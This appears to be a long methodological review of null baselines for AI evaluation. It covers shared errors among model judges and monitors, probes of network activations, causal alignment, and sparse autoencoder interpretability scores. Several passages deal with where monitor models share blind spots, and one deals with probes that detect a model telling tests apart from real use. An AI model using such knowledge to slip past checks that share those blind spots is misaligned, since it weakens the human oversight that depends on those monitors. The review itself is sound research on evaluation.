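Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if wrong answers were random. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with an expected 12.7%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.40 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

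This chance term assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of mistakes and the other two 15% each, two models with unrelated errors would still choose the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Such uneven options seem to be common in the test used in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

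A majority vote can also do worse than the best model simply because the other voters are weaker, so it is better to compare the vote with a simulation of independent voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports such a simulation for nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority label from 100 people. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate, but the real panel's vote was 72.0% accurate.

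Kohli converts the average correlation between judges' errors into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Choosing a checker from another model family may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept shares e₁ and e₂ of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

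e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts of 15 open-weight models from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. They conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family. That may not hold for very accurate checkers. At a correlation of 0.3, two checkers that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 8.8%, about twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent. If each accepts only 1%, both will accept 0.31%, about 31 times the expected 0.01%.

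### Items that are hard for everyone

Error consistency and CAPA both assume that every item is equally hard. Suppose two models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both always get the 500 easy ones right, and on the 500 hard ones each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the other. On average, they would get these results:

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy questions | 500 | 0 | 0 |
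| 500 hard questions | 180 | 240 | 80 |
| All 1,000 questions | 680 | 240 | 80 |
| Expected from accuracy alone | 640 | 320 | 40 |

Each model is 80% accurate, so chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Observed agreement is 0.76, which gives an error consistency of (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. But the only thing the models have in common is that they find the same questions hard. On the hard questions alone, observed and chance agreement are both 0.52, so error consistency is zero. The same pattern on four-option questions gives a CAPA of 0.15.

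*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tests how much question difficulty matters in real data. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. The null model assumes that errors are independent once ability and difficulty are known. On two large sets of leaderboard results, adding difficulty to the null model greatly reduced the excess correlation between AI models, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

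However, Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of the same models they were comparing. If all the models get a question wrong because of a shared flaw, the method treats the question as hard and doesn't count the flaw as excess correlation. When they used only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation between those models shrank to the level of noise, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough null model can explain any pattern of shared errors. It can do this by giving each model a separate probability of success on each question, set to one if the model got the question right and zero if it got it wrong.

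Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item. He sorted the items into three bands of difficulty and shuffled each judge's errors within each band. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.06 after shuffling, compared with 0.39 in the real data. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or 13.5% with ten bands. These figures are probably too low, because the bands are coarse and some items may be hard for models but not for people.

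In a simpler check, Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models got them right and found that average CAPA was nearly the same in each group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why more capable models make more similar errors. But they averaged over models of all capability levels, so the check doesn't show whether the trend holds among questions of equal difficulty.

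A null model matched for difficulty needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models under comparison or their close relatives. It could come from the answers of people or of a varied set of other models. The measure should be fine enough that questions grouped together are about equally hard. For multiple-choice questions, it should also account for how tempting each wrong option is. Researchers can then shuffle one model's answers among similar questions and see how much agreement remains.

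### Whether shared difficulty is a risk

Shared failures matter even when shared difficulty explains them. In the example of 1,000 questions, the first model makes 200 mistakes. If the second model's errors were unrelated, it would answer 80% of those 200 questions correctly and expose 160 mistakes by disagreeing. But all 200 are hard questions, which it answers correctly only 60% of the time, so it exposes 120. Measured against a difficulty-matched null model, the two models would score zero, even though 80 mistakes go unexposed, twice the 40 that accuracy alone would predict.

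If a team wants to know how much protection a second model provides, the number of mistakes that model misses matters more than why it misses them. The chance term in error consistency is right for this purpose because it shows how far the pair falls short of two models with unrelated errors. A difficulty-matched null model helps the team decide how to reduce the shared errors. If the correlation between the models' errors disappears after matching, another model of similar ability will probably fail on the same questions, and the team may need a more accurate checker or a different kind of evidence. If the correlation remains, the models may share something in their training or instructions, and a checker that lacks it could help.

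### Errors that leave agreement unchanged

In the cases so far, researchers knew which answers were right. In practice, teams often use agreement between models because they don't know this. Gun (2026) studied such a case in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*. Four open-weight models read excerpts from 15,600 annual reports of US companies and flagged those that stated a numerical debt covenant threshold, which is a limit that a borrower has agreed to keep to, such as debt of no more than four times earnings.

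Gun changed one rule that all four models shared, so that attached loan contracts counted as well as the body of each report. Every model then flagged 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points more reports, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Most of the affected reports went from "no" to "yes" for both models. The change also reduced the measured rise in the share of reports with a threshold between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025, from about 13 points to less than 8.

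Agreement barely changed because it doesn't depend on the true answer or on errors that all the models share. Gun treats each yes-or-no output as the true answer after up to two flips, one from an error shared by all the models and one from the model's own error. Two models then disagree on a report only if exactly one of them makes an error of its own, so the models can agree equally well on a report whether they are all right or all wrong.

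Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. Kappa rose by 0.008 to 0.016 in all six pairs of models when contracts counted, while AC1, which uses a different chance term, fell by 0.004 to 0.009. For the two Gemma models, Gun's figures work out as follows:

| | Body only | Body and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged by each model | 20.00% and 21.09% | 22.95% and 24.02% |
| Disagreement | 5.32% | 5.38% |
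| Kappa's chance agreement | 0.673 | 0.641 |
| Kappa | 0.837 | 0.850 |
| AC1's chance agreement | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| AC1 | 0.921 | 0.916 |

The models agreed almost exactly as often as before. The two coefficients moved in opposite directions only because the share of flagged reports came closer to one half. Neither change shows which rule gives better answers.

Statistical methods that estimate error rates from patterns of agreement have the same limit. Gun fitted Dawid–Skene, a standard model of this kind, which assumes that errors are independent once the true answer is known. When all four AI models answered "no", Dawid–Skene gave a probability below 0.0001 that the report stated a threshold. According to LLM readers that read a sample of reports in full, the real figure was about 5% (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%).

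Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only that 2% to 11% were.

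### What labelled data adds

Error consistency and CAPA both need an answer key, because their chance terms depend on how often each model is right. For oversight, labels are most useful on items where the models agree, because a team that reviews only disagreements never checks those items. Gun's readers found a threshold in 16 of 220 sampled reports that all four models had cleared. All 16 misses came from rules that the models shared. In five of them, for example, the excerpts the models received did not include the relevant passage.

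Labellers can't find such errors if they work from the same excerpts and instructions as the models. Gun had models from Anthropic and OpenAI read whole reports and answer the research question directly. They agreed on 410 of 420 reports. As Gun points out, this agreement can't rule out errors that the two models share, so he also labelled 40 clauses himself without seeing their answers. Of the 30 clauses that had a settled answer, his labels matched it on 24 and differed on two, and he left four undecided.

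Labelling mistakes can also make models' errors look more alike than they are, because every accurate model will seem wrong on a mislabelled item. In another test, Gun examined 11 documents on which a reader disagreed with the unanimous answer of 12 models. The reader was wrong on seven, the models were wrong on two, and the other two were unclear.

A team needs more labels to detect rarer shared errors. If people check 300 randomly chosen items that two monitors both cleared and find no errors, the error rate among such items is below about 1% with 95% confidence. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 without finding an error. Sampling some groups more heavily can help if shared errors are concentrated there. Among the reports that all four of Gun's models cleared, the readers found a threshold in 11 of 60 with a loan contract attached and in 5 of 120 without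 one.

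## What should a probe of a network's internal activations be compared with?

To train a probe, researchers run texts labelled for some property through a network, record its internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) at one layer, and fit a small classifier that predicts the labels from them. If the probe is right on 90% of new texts, the network may have computed the property, the property may be so easy to read from the text that almost any processing would preserve it, or the probe may have computed it from simpler information in the activations. Each null baseline rules out some of these explanations, depending on what it holds fixed.

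| Comparison | What it keeps | What a higher score for the real probe suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Number of labels | The probe isn't guessing blindly |
| Majority label | How common each label is | The probe does more than give the usual answer |
| Shuffled labels | Activations, type of probe, label frequencies | The labels have some link to the texts |
| Control task | Activations, type of probe, identity of each word | The probe does more than memorise words |
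| Word counts | Input text, without any network | The activations offer more than the vocabulary does |
| Fully random weights | Input text, architecture, type of probe | Training made the property easier to read |
| Random blocks above trained embeddings | The above, plus the learned vector for each word | Training of the later layers made a difference |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | The property lines up with particular neurons |
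| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later training made the property easier to read |

Some baselines suit only certain claims. A standard linear probe gets the same score on rotated activations as on the originals, because training can rotate the probe's weights to match. Rotated activations are therefore no use as a baseline for the claim that a layer encodes something, though they are useful for claims about single neurons.

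### Shuffled labels

To test a probe with shuffled labels, researchers reassign the labels at random and train the probe again. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-way classification of the evidence given to a language model. Across 13 models, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, almost exactly one third.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from activations during the model's reasoning. The probe was right 87.98% of the time, against 28.24% for a probe trained on random labels. From this gap, the paper concludes that the probe reads out information and doesn't do extra computation of its own.

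Comparing a probe with one trained and tested on random labels doesn't show how much of its accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than from the network's activations. If each text gets its label at random, the training texts don't help to predict the labels of the test texts, so even a very powerful probe will score close to chance. The comparison is still a good check for mistakes such as test texts leaking into the training set.

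### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure that, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed random tasks that a probe can learn. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. The control task works as follows:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, keeping the tags about as common as they really are.
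2. Use the same tag wherever the word occurs, in both the training and the test texts.
3. Train the same type of probe on these tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is called selectivity.

A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

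| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network is barely better than the linear probe at predicting the real tags, but it learns meaningless tags far better, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably make them more selective.

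Selectivity also showed a clearer difference than accuracy between ELMo's second layer and an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. Selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Linear probes scored 96.6% and 96.3%, which alone would suggest that the second layer adds almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang argue that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that does equally well there must be relying on something other than word identity.

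The size of that advantage depends on subtracting control accuracy from accuracy on the real task. If we instead treat control accuracy as the chance level in the general formula, ELMo's first and second layers both score 0.90 and the untrained network scores 0.85. Neither calculation is strictly a chance correction, because control accuracy comes from a different task and isn't what an uninformed probe would score on the real one.

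Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising memorisation. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. But knowing a language involves much memorising, and a weak probe may miss information that the activations contain. They recommend using the most accurate probe available and changing the comparison to how much more it learns from the activations than from a fixed vector for each word. In their tests on 11 languages, BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech than such vectors in only five, and the gain was never more than 9% of the total.

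A high control score may come from the activations rather than the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random tags. Activations that make words easy to identify help any probe memorise the tags, so selectivity depends on both the probe and the activations.

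### Choosing what to hold fixed

Control tasks hold word identity fixed because it is an obvious shortcut in tagging, but other problems have other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state occurred.

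The paper therefore compares its probes with ones trained on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate and removes any other link between state and label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the ones trained on shuffled labels, with average leads in AUROC of 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B. Shuffling across all positions would have kept the comparison probes from using the shortcut, so the real probes would have gotten credit for it.

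Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, has a similar problem with format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared its trained probes, which had an AUROC of 0.7 or more, with random directions in activation space, which had an AUROC of about 0.5 in all six models. The average for random directions has to be 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4 and both directions are equally likely, but the narrow spread around 0.5 shows that few directions separate the two kinds of prompt. The comparison doesn't show whether the trained probe responds to the prompt being a test or to the way test questions are laid out.

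According to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), probes can reach almost 100% on the usual comparison of benchmark questions with casual requests by using format alone. The paper adds benchmark-style prompts from a deployment setting and casual prompts from an evaluation setting, so format no longer predicts the label. Changing the data this way is often better than adding a null, because it also removes the shortcut from the probe's own score.

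*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of null can matter. The researchers used BERT's word vectors to predict the features that people associate with 541 nouns, such as "bird" for "raven". They got an F1 score of 0.25, based on the ten highest-ranked features. The score fell to 0.01 when they replaced the whole table of features with random numbers, but only to 0.10 when they gave each noun random features and kept the number of features the same. The structure of the table therefore accounts for part of the original score.

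The method's maximum score was also far below 1. It scored only 0.27 when Herasimchyk and colleagues used the feature table to predict itself. If chance is the score from random numbers (0.01) and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is (0.25 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 0.24. If chance is the score from random features (0.10) and the maximum is 0.27, the corrected score is (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.27 − 0.10) = 0.88.

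On another dataset, in which people rated how strongly words relate to qualities such as brightness, the correlation between predicted and real ratings was 0.74. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced the ratings with the difference in length between the two words and got 0.71. A measure of whether similar words stayed close together distinguished the two cases better, with 0.56 for the real ratings and 0.30 for the length differences. Comparing with a null can therefore reveal that the score itself is poor.

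### Comparing with random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a probe's score on it shows how much the probe can get from the input and the architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three tests that use this baseline, each with 100 random networks.

The sentiment test described earlier could not distinguish any layer of BERT from random copies. Its probes used the average activation over each of 1,000 sentences. BERT's lead over the random copies tended to grow in later layers, so the result is only weak evidence that training adds nothing there.

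In the part-of-speech test on 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and they did so by much less than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common tag.

The third test used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random networks in this test kept Pythia's learned word vectors, or embeddings, and had random weights only in the blocks of layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, meaning it explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. After the random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38. Probes on the trained model's final layers beat those on the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, and the paper concludes that the model learns to encode location beyond what the embeddings contain.

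The comparison with random blocks doesn't show on its own that the trained blocks add something. Blocks that passed the embeddings through unchanged would keep an R² of 0.45, easily beating the random blocks' 0.38, without computing anything about places. The trained blocks therefore have to beat 0.45 as well. The 25 standard deviations also partly reflect how little the random networks vary, and the paper describes the improvement itself as slight.

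### Why a tie doesn't mean the information is absent

A random network still gives each word its own vector. A probe trained on the average over a sentence can therefore learn that "dull" goes with bad reviews and "superb" with good ones, even though the network was never trained on reviews. Comparing probes on trained and random networks measures what training the network adds. In the part-of-speech test, the layers that failed to beat random networks still contained information about parts of speech. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that much of this information is already available from the individual words and is preserved by random layers.

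In principle, a network's activations nearly always contain the information a probe is trained to extract. Pimentel and colleagues point out that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence can be recovered from them, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this condition almost surely holds for transformers, the standard architecture of language models, with random weights. A probe's score therefore measures how easily a given type of probe can extract a property with a given amount of data.

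The amount of data used to train a probe can change how a trained network compares with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang describe a study by Zhang and Bowman in which untrained networks almost matched trained ones at part-of-speech tagging, but fell clearly behind when the probes had fewer training examples. This doesn't always happen. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Cutting the labelled data to 10% increased the trained network's margin over the untrained one by more than 0.02 in only 5 of 18 cases, and in three of those five the trained network was still not ahead.

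Whether a tie with a random network matters depends on what the probe is for. If a team claims that a model has learned to represent deception, an equally accurate probe of a random network undermines that claim. If the team only wants a working detector, the tie doesn't make the probe any less accurate, but a classifier that reads the text directly may do the same job. For this reason, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which probes a model at successive points in its training, required one of its probes for moral judgements to beat a classifier based on word frequencies by at least 10 percentage points.

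A probe may score higher on a trained model than on a random network even if the model doesn't use the information. A property can be easy to read from a layer and have no effect on the model's output.

### How many random networks are needed

One random network is too few for a comparison, because random networks differ from one another. In the study of brain recordings, two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. In one task, detecting the brain's response to an event, five of six trained networks beat their random counterparts by 0.032 to 0.065. The smallest of these leads is about the same as the average difference between two random versions.

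With more random networks, we can calculate a Monte Carlo p-value, so called because it comes from repeated random draws. If B is the number of random networks, then:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The formula ranks the real network together with the B random ones. If the real network were another random network, it would be equally likely to have any rank, so its probability of ranking first would be 1 / (B + 1). If three of 100 random networks match or beat the real one, p is 4/101 = 0.04. If none does, p is 1/101 = 0.0099, the lowest value possible with 100 random networks. With 20, the lowest possible value is 1/21 = 0.048, which is still below 0.05.

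Testing probes on many layers also requires correcting for the number of tests. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 46%. The "dead salmon" in the paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without this correction.

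The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For BERT's 12 layers, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042, and p can only be that low with at least 239 random networks. With 100, no layer could pass, however well its probe did, so the part-of-speech result for the middle layers would need more random networks to pass.

An alternative that takes less compute is to record each random network's best score across all layers, then compare the real network's score at each layer with those 100 maximums. The reasoning is the same as for comparing the best of ten prompts with the best of ten random guessers. This method accounts for the number of layers without lowering the threshold, but it is strict on layers where all networks tend to score low.

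### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal alignment is meant to go further than probing by testing whether a network's internal states work like the steps of a proposed algorithm. Suppose a model reads "Anna and Ben were at the market. Ben gave a pear to" and has to continue with "Anna". A possible algorithm first works out whether the giver is the person named first or second, and then picks the other one. The test has four steps:

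1. Choose a layer and fit an alignment map, a reversible transformation of its activations, so that a few of the transformed numbers represent the algorithm's intermediate variable (here, which person is the giver).
2. Run the network on two sentences and copy those numbers from the second run into the first.
3. Reverse the transformation and let the network finish the first sentence.
4. Check whether the answer matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. If the giver in the second sentence is the person named first, the answer should change from "Anna" to "Ben".

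The share of matches on new sentences is called interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually restrict the alignment map to linear transformations, but Sutter and colleagues used neural networks as maps. On this task, they reached 100% accuracy with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though a random model can't do the task at all. If random networks score 100%, the corrected score for a trained network is undefined (zero divided by zero).

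They also prove that any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves the task, provided that the network's layers preserve all information about the input and can produce every possible output, and that some milder conditions hold. The proof doesn't show that such an alignment can be learned from limited data, but the experiments show that it often can, even for networks that don't solve the task.

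A trained network may still implement the algorithm. The result shows only that a sufficiently flexible map can succeed whether or not the network does, because fitting the map means searching for changes to the activations that produce the desired answers. This is the causal counterpart of a powerful probe learning a control task. As one sign of this, the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but did badly on sentences with names absent from training.

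The usual reply is that only some maps should count as evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses linear maps as a plausible default, because if a linear map can extract some information, later parts of the network can probably use it easily too. The paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model in which a variable of this kind has a non-linear form, though researchers have found non-linear representations in small networks trained on artificial tasks. It also notes a dispute in neuroscience over whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive.

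Results from Sutter and colleagues give this reply some support. For the largest Pythia model, a flexible map was nearly perfectly accurate throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, but it was sometimes higher than the model's, so the linear map may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Even then, fitting the same type of map to random networks, and testing it on unfamiliar names, would show how much of the score the map can produce by itself.

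## Can automatic explanation scores tell a trained network from a random one?

In many tests, automatic explanation scores can't distinguish a trained network from a random one. Researchers use language models to describe what parts of a network respond to and to score how well each description fits. Descriptions of networks with random weights often score nearly as high as descriptions of trained ones. Most of these tests concern sparse autoencoders.

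### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for a property that researchers have chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into parts without using any labels. It consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activations at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a direction in activation space and adds up the results to reconstruct the original activations:

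activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + a constant

Each feature consists of a direction d and a number z, which measures how strongly the feature fires. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few features firing at once.

The method assumes that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. If so, a single neuron will respond to several unrelated concepts, but a feature might correspond to just one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The autoencoders turned the 2,304 activations for each token (a word or part of a word) into 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at a time.

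### How a description gets its score

People can't describe tens of thousands of features by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used automatic pipeline, which works as follows:

1. Run a large sample of text, in their case 10 million tokens, through the network and record where each feature fires.
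2. Show a language model 40 short passages on which the feature fires, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and ask it for a description.
3. Give the description to a second model, the scorer, and ask it to predict where the feature fires in other passages.

The three main scores differ in what the scorer has to predict:

| Score | What the scorer predicts | Usual measure | Nominal chance level |
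|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the feature fires on each token | Correlation between predicted and real values | 0 |
| Detection | Whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage | AUROC or balanced accuracy | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are ones that fit the description | AUROC or balanced accuracy | 0.5 |

A description that names the right tokens but misses the context they need will do better on fuzzing than on detection. None of the three shows what happens to the network's output when someone changes a feature, which data on when it fires can't in general determine, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

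Some versions have a different chance level. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that SAEBench, a standard set of tests, scores each feature by plain accuracy on 14 passages and samples ten passages at random. If all ten are among the 14 and the feature is inactive in them, a scorer that always answers "no" is right on ten of the 14, or 71%. Chanin (2026) measured an average of 0.839 on this test for a public autoencoder in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Corrected for chance, that score is 0.68 if chance is 0.5, but 0.44 if chance is 0.71.

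Base rates matter here too. Paulo and colleagues note that a feature typically fires in less than 0.01% of contexts, while test sets usually contain a much higher share of activating passages. In ordinary text, fewer than one in 1,000 of the passages flagged by a scorer with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 would actually activate the feature.

### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network baseline to this pipeline. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each:

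| Version | What is random | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | Architecture and input text |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | All weights | Also the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back | Also the learned vector for each token |
| Control | The input vector, drawn afresh every time a token occurs | All trained weights |

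For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and calculated fuzzing scores. The scores for the trained and randomised networks were much closer to each other than to the control's. This held across model sizes and layers, and the autoencoders' reconstruction errors followed a broadly similar pattern.

In the control, a token has no consistent input vector. In every other version, no matter how random, each token has its own vector, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that fires on one token. Such features are easy to describe and score. In an untrained Pythia 6.9B, one feature fired on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Its description began "Nouns denoting people who train others", which is wrong about the shoes, but a scorer could still use it to find the token.

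The scores were also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. On Pythia 1B, autoencoders with very few features reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones but had similar explanation scores.

### What the average hides

Heap and colleagues suspected that trained and random networks had different kinds of features despite their similar average scores. To check, they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens, using the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is a token's share of the feature's total activity in its top passages. The entropy is zero for a feature that fires on only one token and rises as the activity spreads over more tokens.

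In trained networks, entropy increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised networks it was generally lower and did not show this increase. For Pythia 6.9B, Heap and colleagues also plotted each feature's entropy against its explanation score. Features that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions in the randomised networks, but some such features in the trained network had good ones.

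Entropy is an imperfect measure of abstraction, because a feature that fires on a random assortment of tokens also has high entropy. It is more useful alongside the explanation score, which should be low for such a feature. A team could compare the explanation scores of trained and random networks only on features with similar entropy, so that a large number of single-token features doesn't dominate both averages.

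Harder test passages could also help. If a feature fires on "trainers" only when the word means shoes, the non-activating passages should include some that use the word for tennis coaches. Random passages rarely contain the word, so a description that mentions only the word would score almost as well on them as one that gives the right meaning.

### Whether features of the text are a failure

One reply to Heap and colleagues is that features of a random network can be real features of the text. Language has many items, only a few of which occur at a time, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. Heap and colleagues show that this is possible in a simple case, because multiplying sparse combinations of directions by any matrix gives sparse combinations of new directions. They also found that small random networks made even unstructured noise look sparser, so part of the structure may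 come from the architecture. They leave open which explanation matters more.

On either explanation, a description such as "the word 'papers'" can be accurate, and the explanation score then correctly measures how well it predicts where the feature fires. But a high average score isn't evidence that the network learned something interesting. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

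### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The autoencoder's set of feature directions is often called a dictionary, so these baselines are partly random dictionaries. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | What is random | What is still trained | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
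|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Only the starting point | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction must stay near a random start | The encoder, and the directions within that limit | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | All directions | The encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | The activation patterns that make each feature fire | The firing thresholds and the decoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

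Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new texts. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. Causal editing changes features to alter one fact, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan, and checks that other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same.

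The paper's summary compares the baselines with fully trained autoencoders on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, the baseline figures for probing and editing come from different versions. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing. No single baseline in the table matches the trained autoencoder on both.

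The differences are also more consistent than the word "match" in the summary suggests. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between trained and partly random versions, across two models, three layers and two types of autoencoder. The trained version was significantly better on probing in 21 comparisons and on editing in 20. With only three training runs per version, the tests could easily have missed smaller differences in the other comparisons.

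Chanin's audit helps to judge whether the gaps of 0.03 are real. He scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds to find how far apart two scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise. The threshold was 0.016 for explanation scores and 0.035 for single-feature probing, so the gap in explanation scores is probably real, while the gap in probing could be noise. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because Chanin used a different autoencoder and a somewhat different explanation test.

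### How random the baselines are

Explanation scores depend on when a feature fires. The encoder determines this, and it can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Korznikov and colleagues also drew the frozen decoder's random directions so that they varied in the same way as real activations, which means the directions contain some information about the network.

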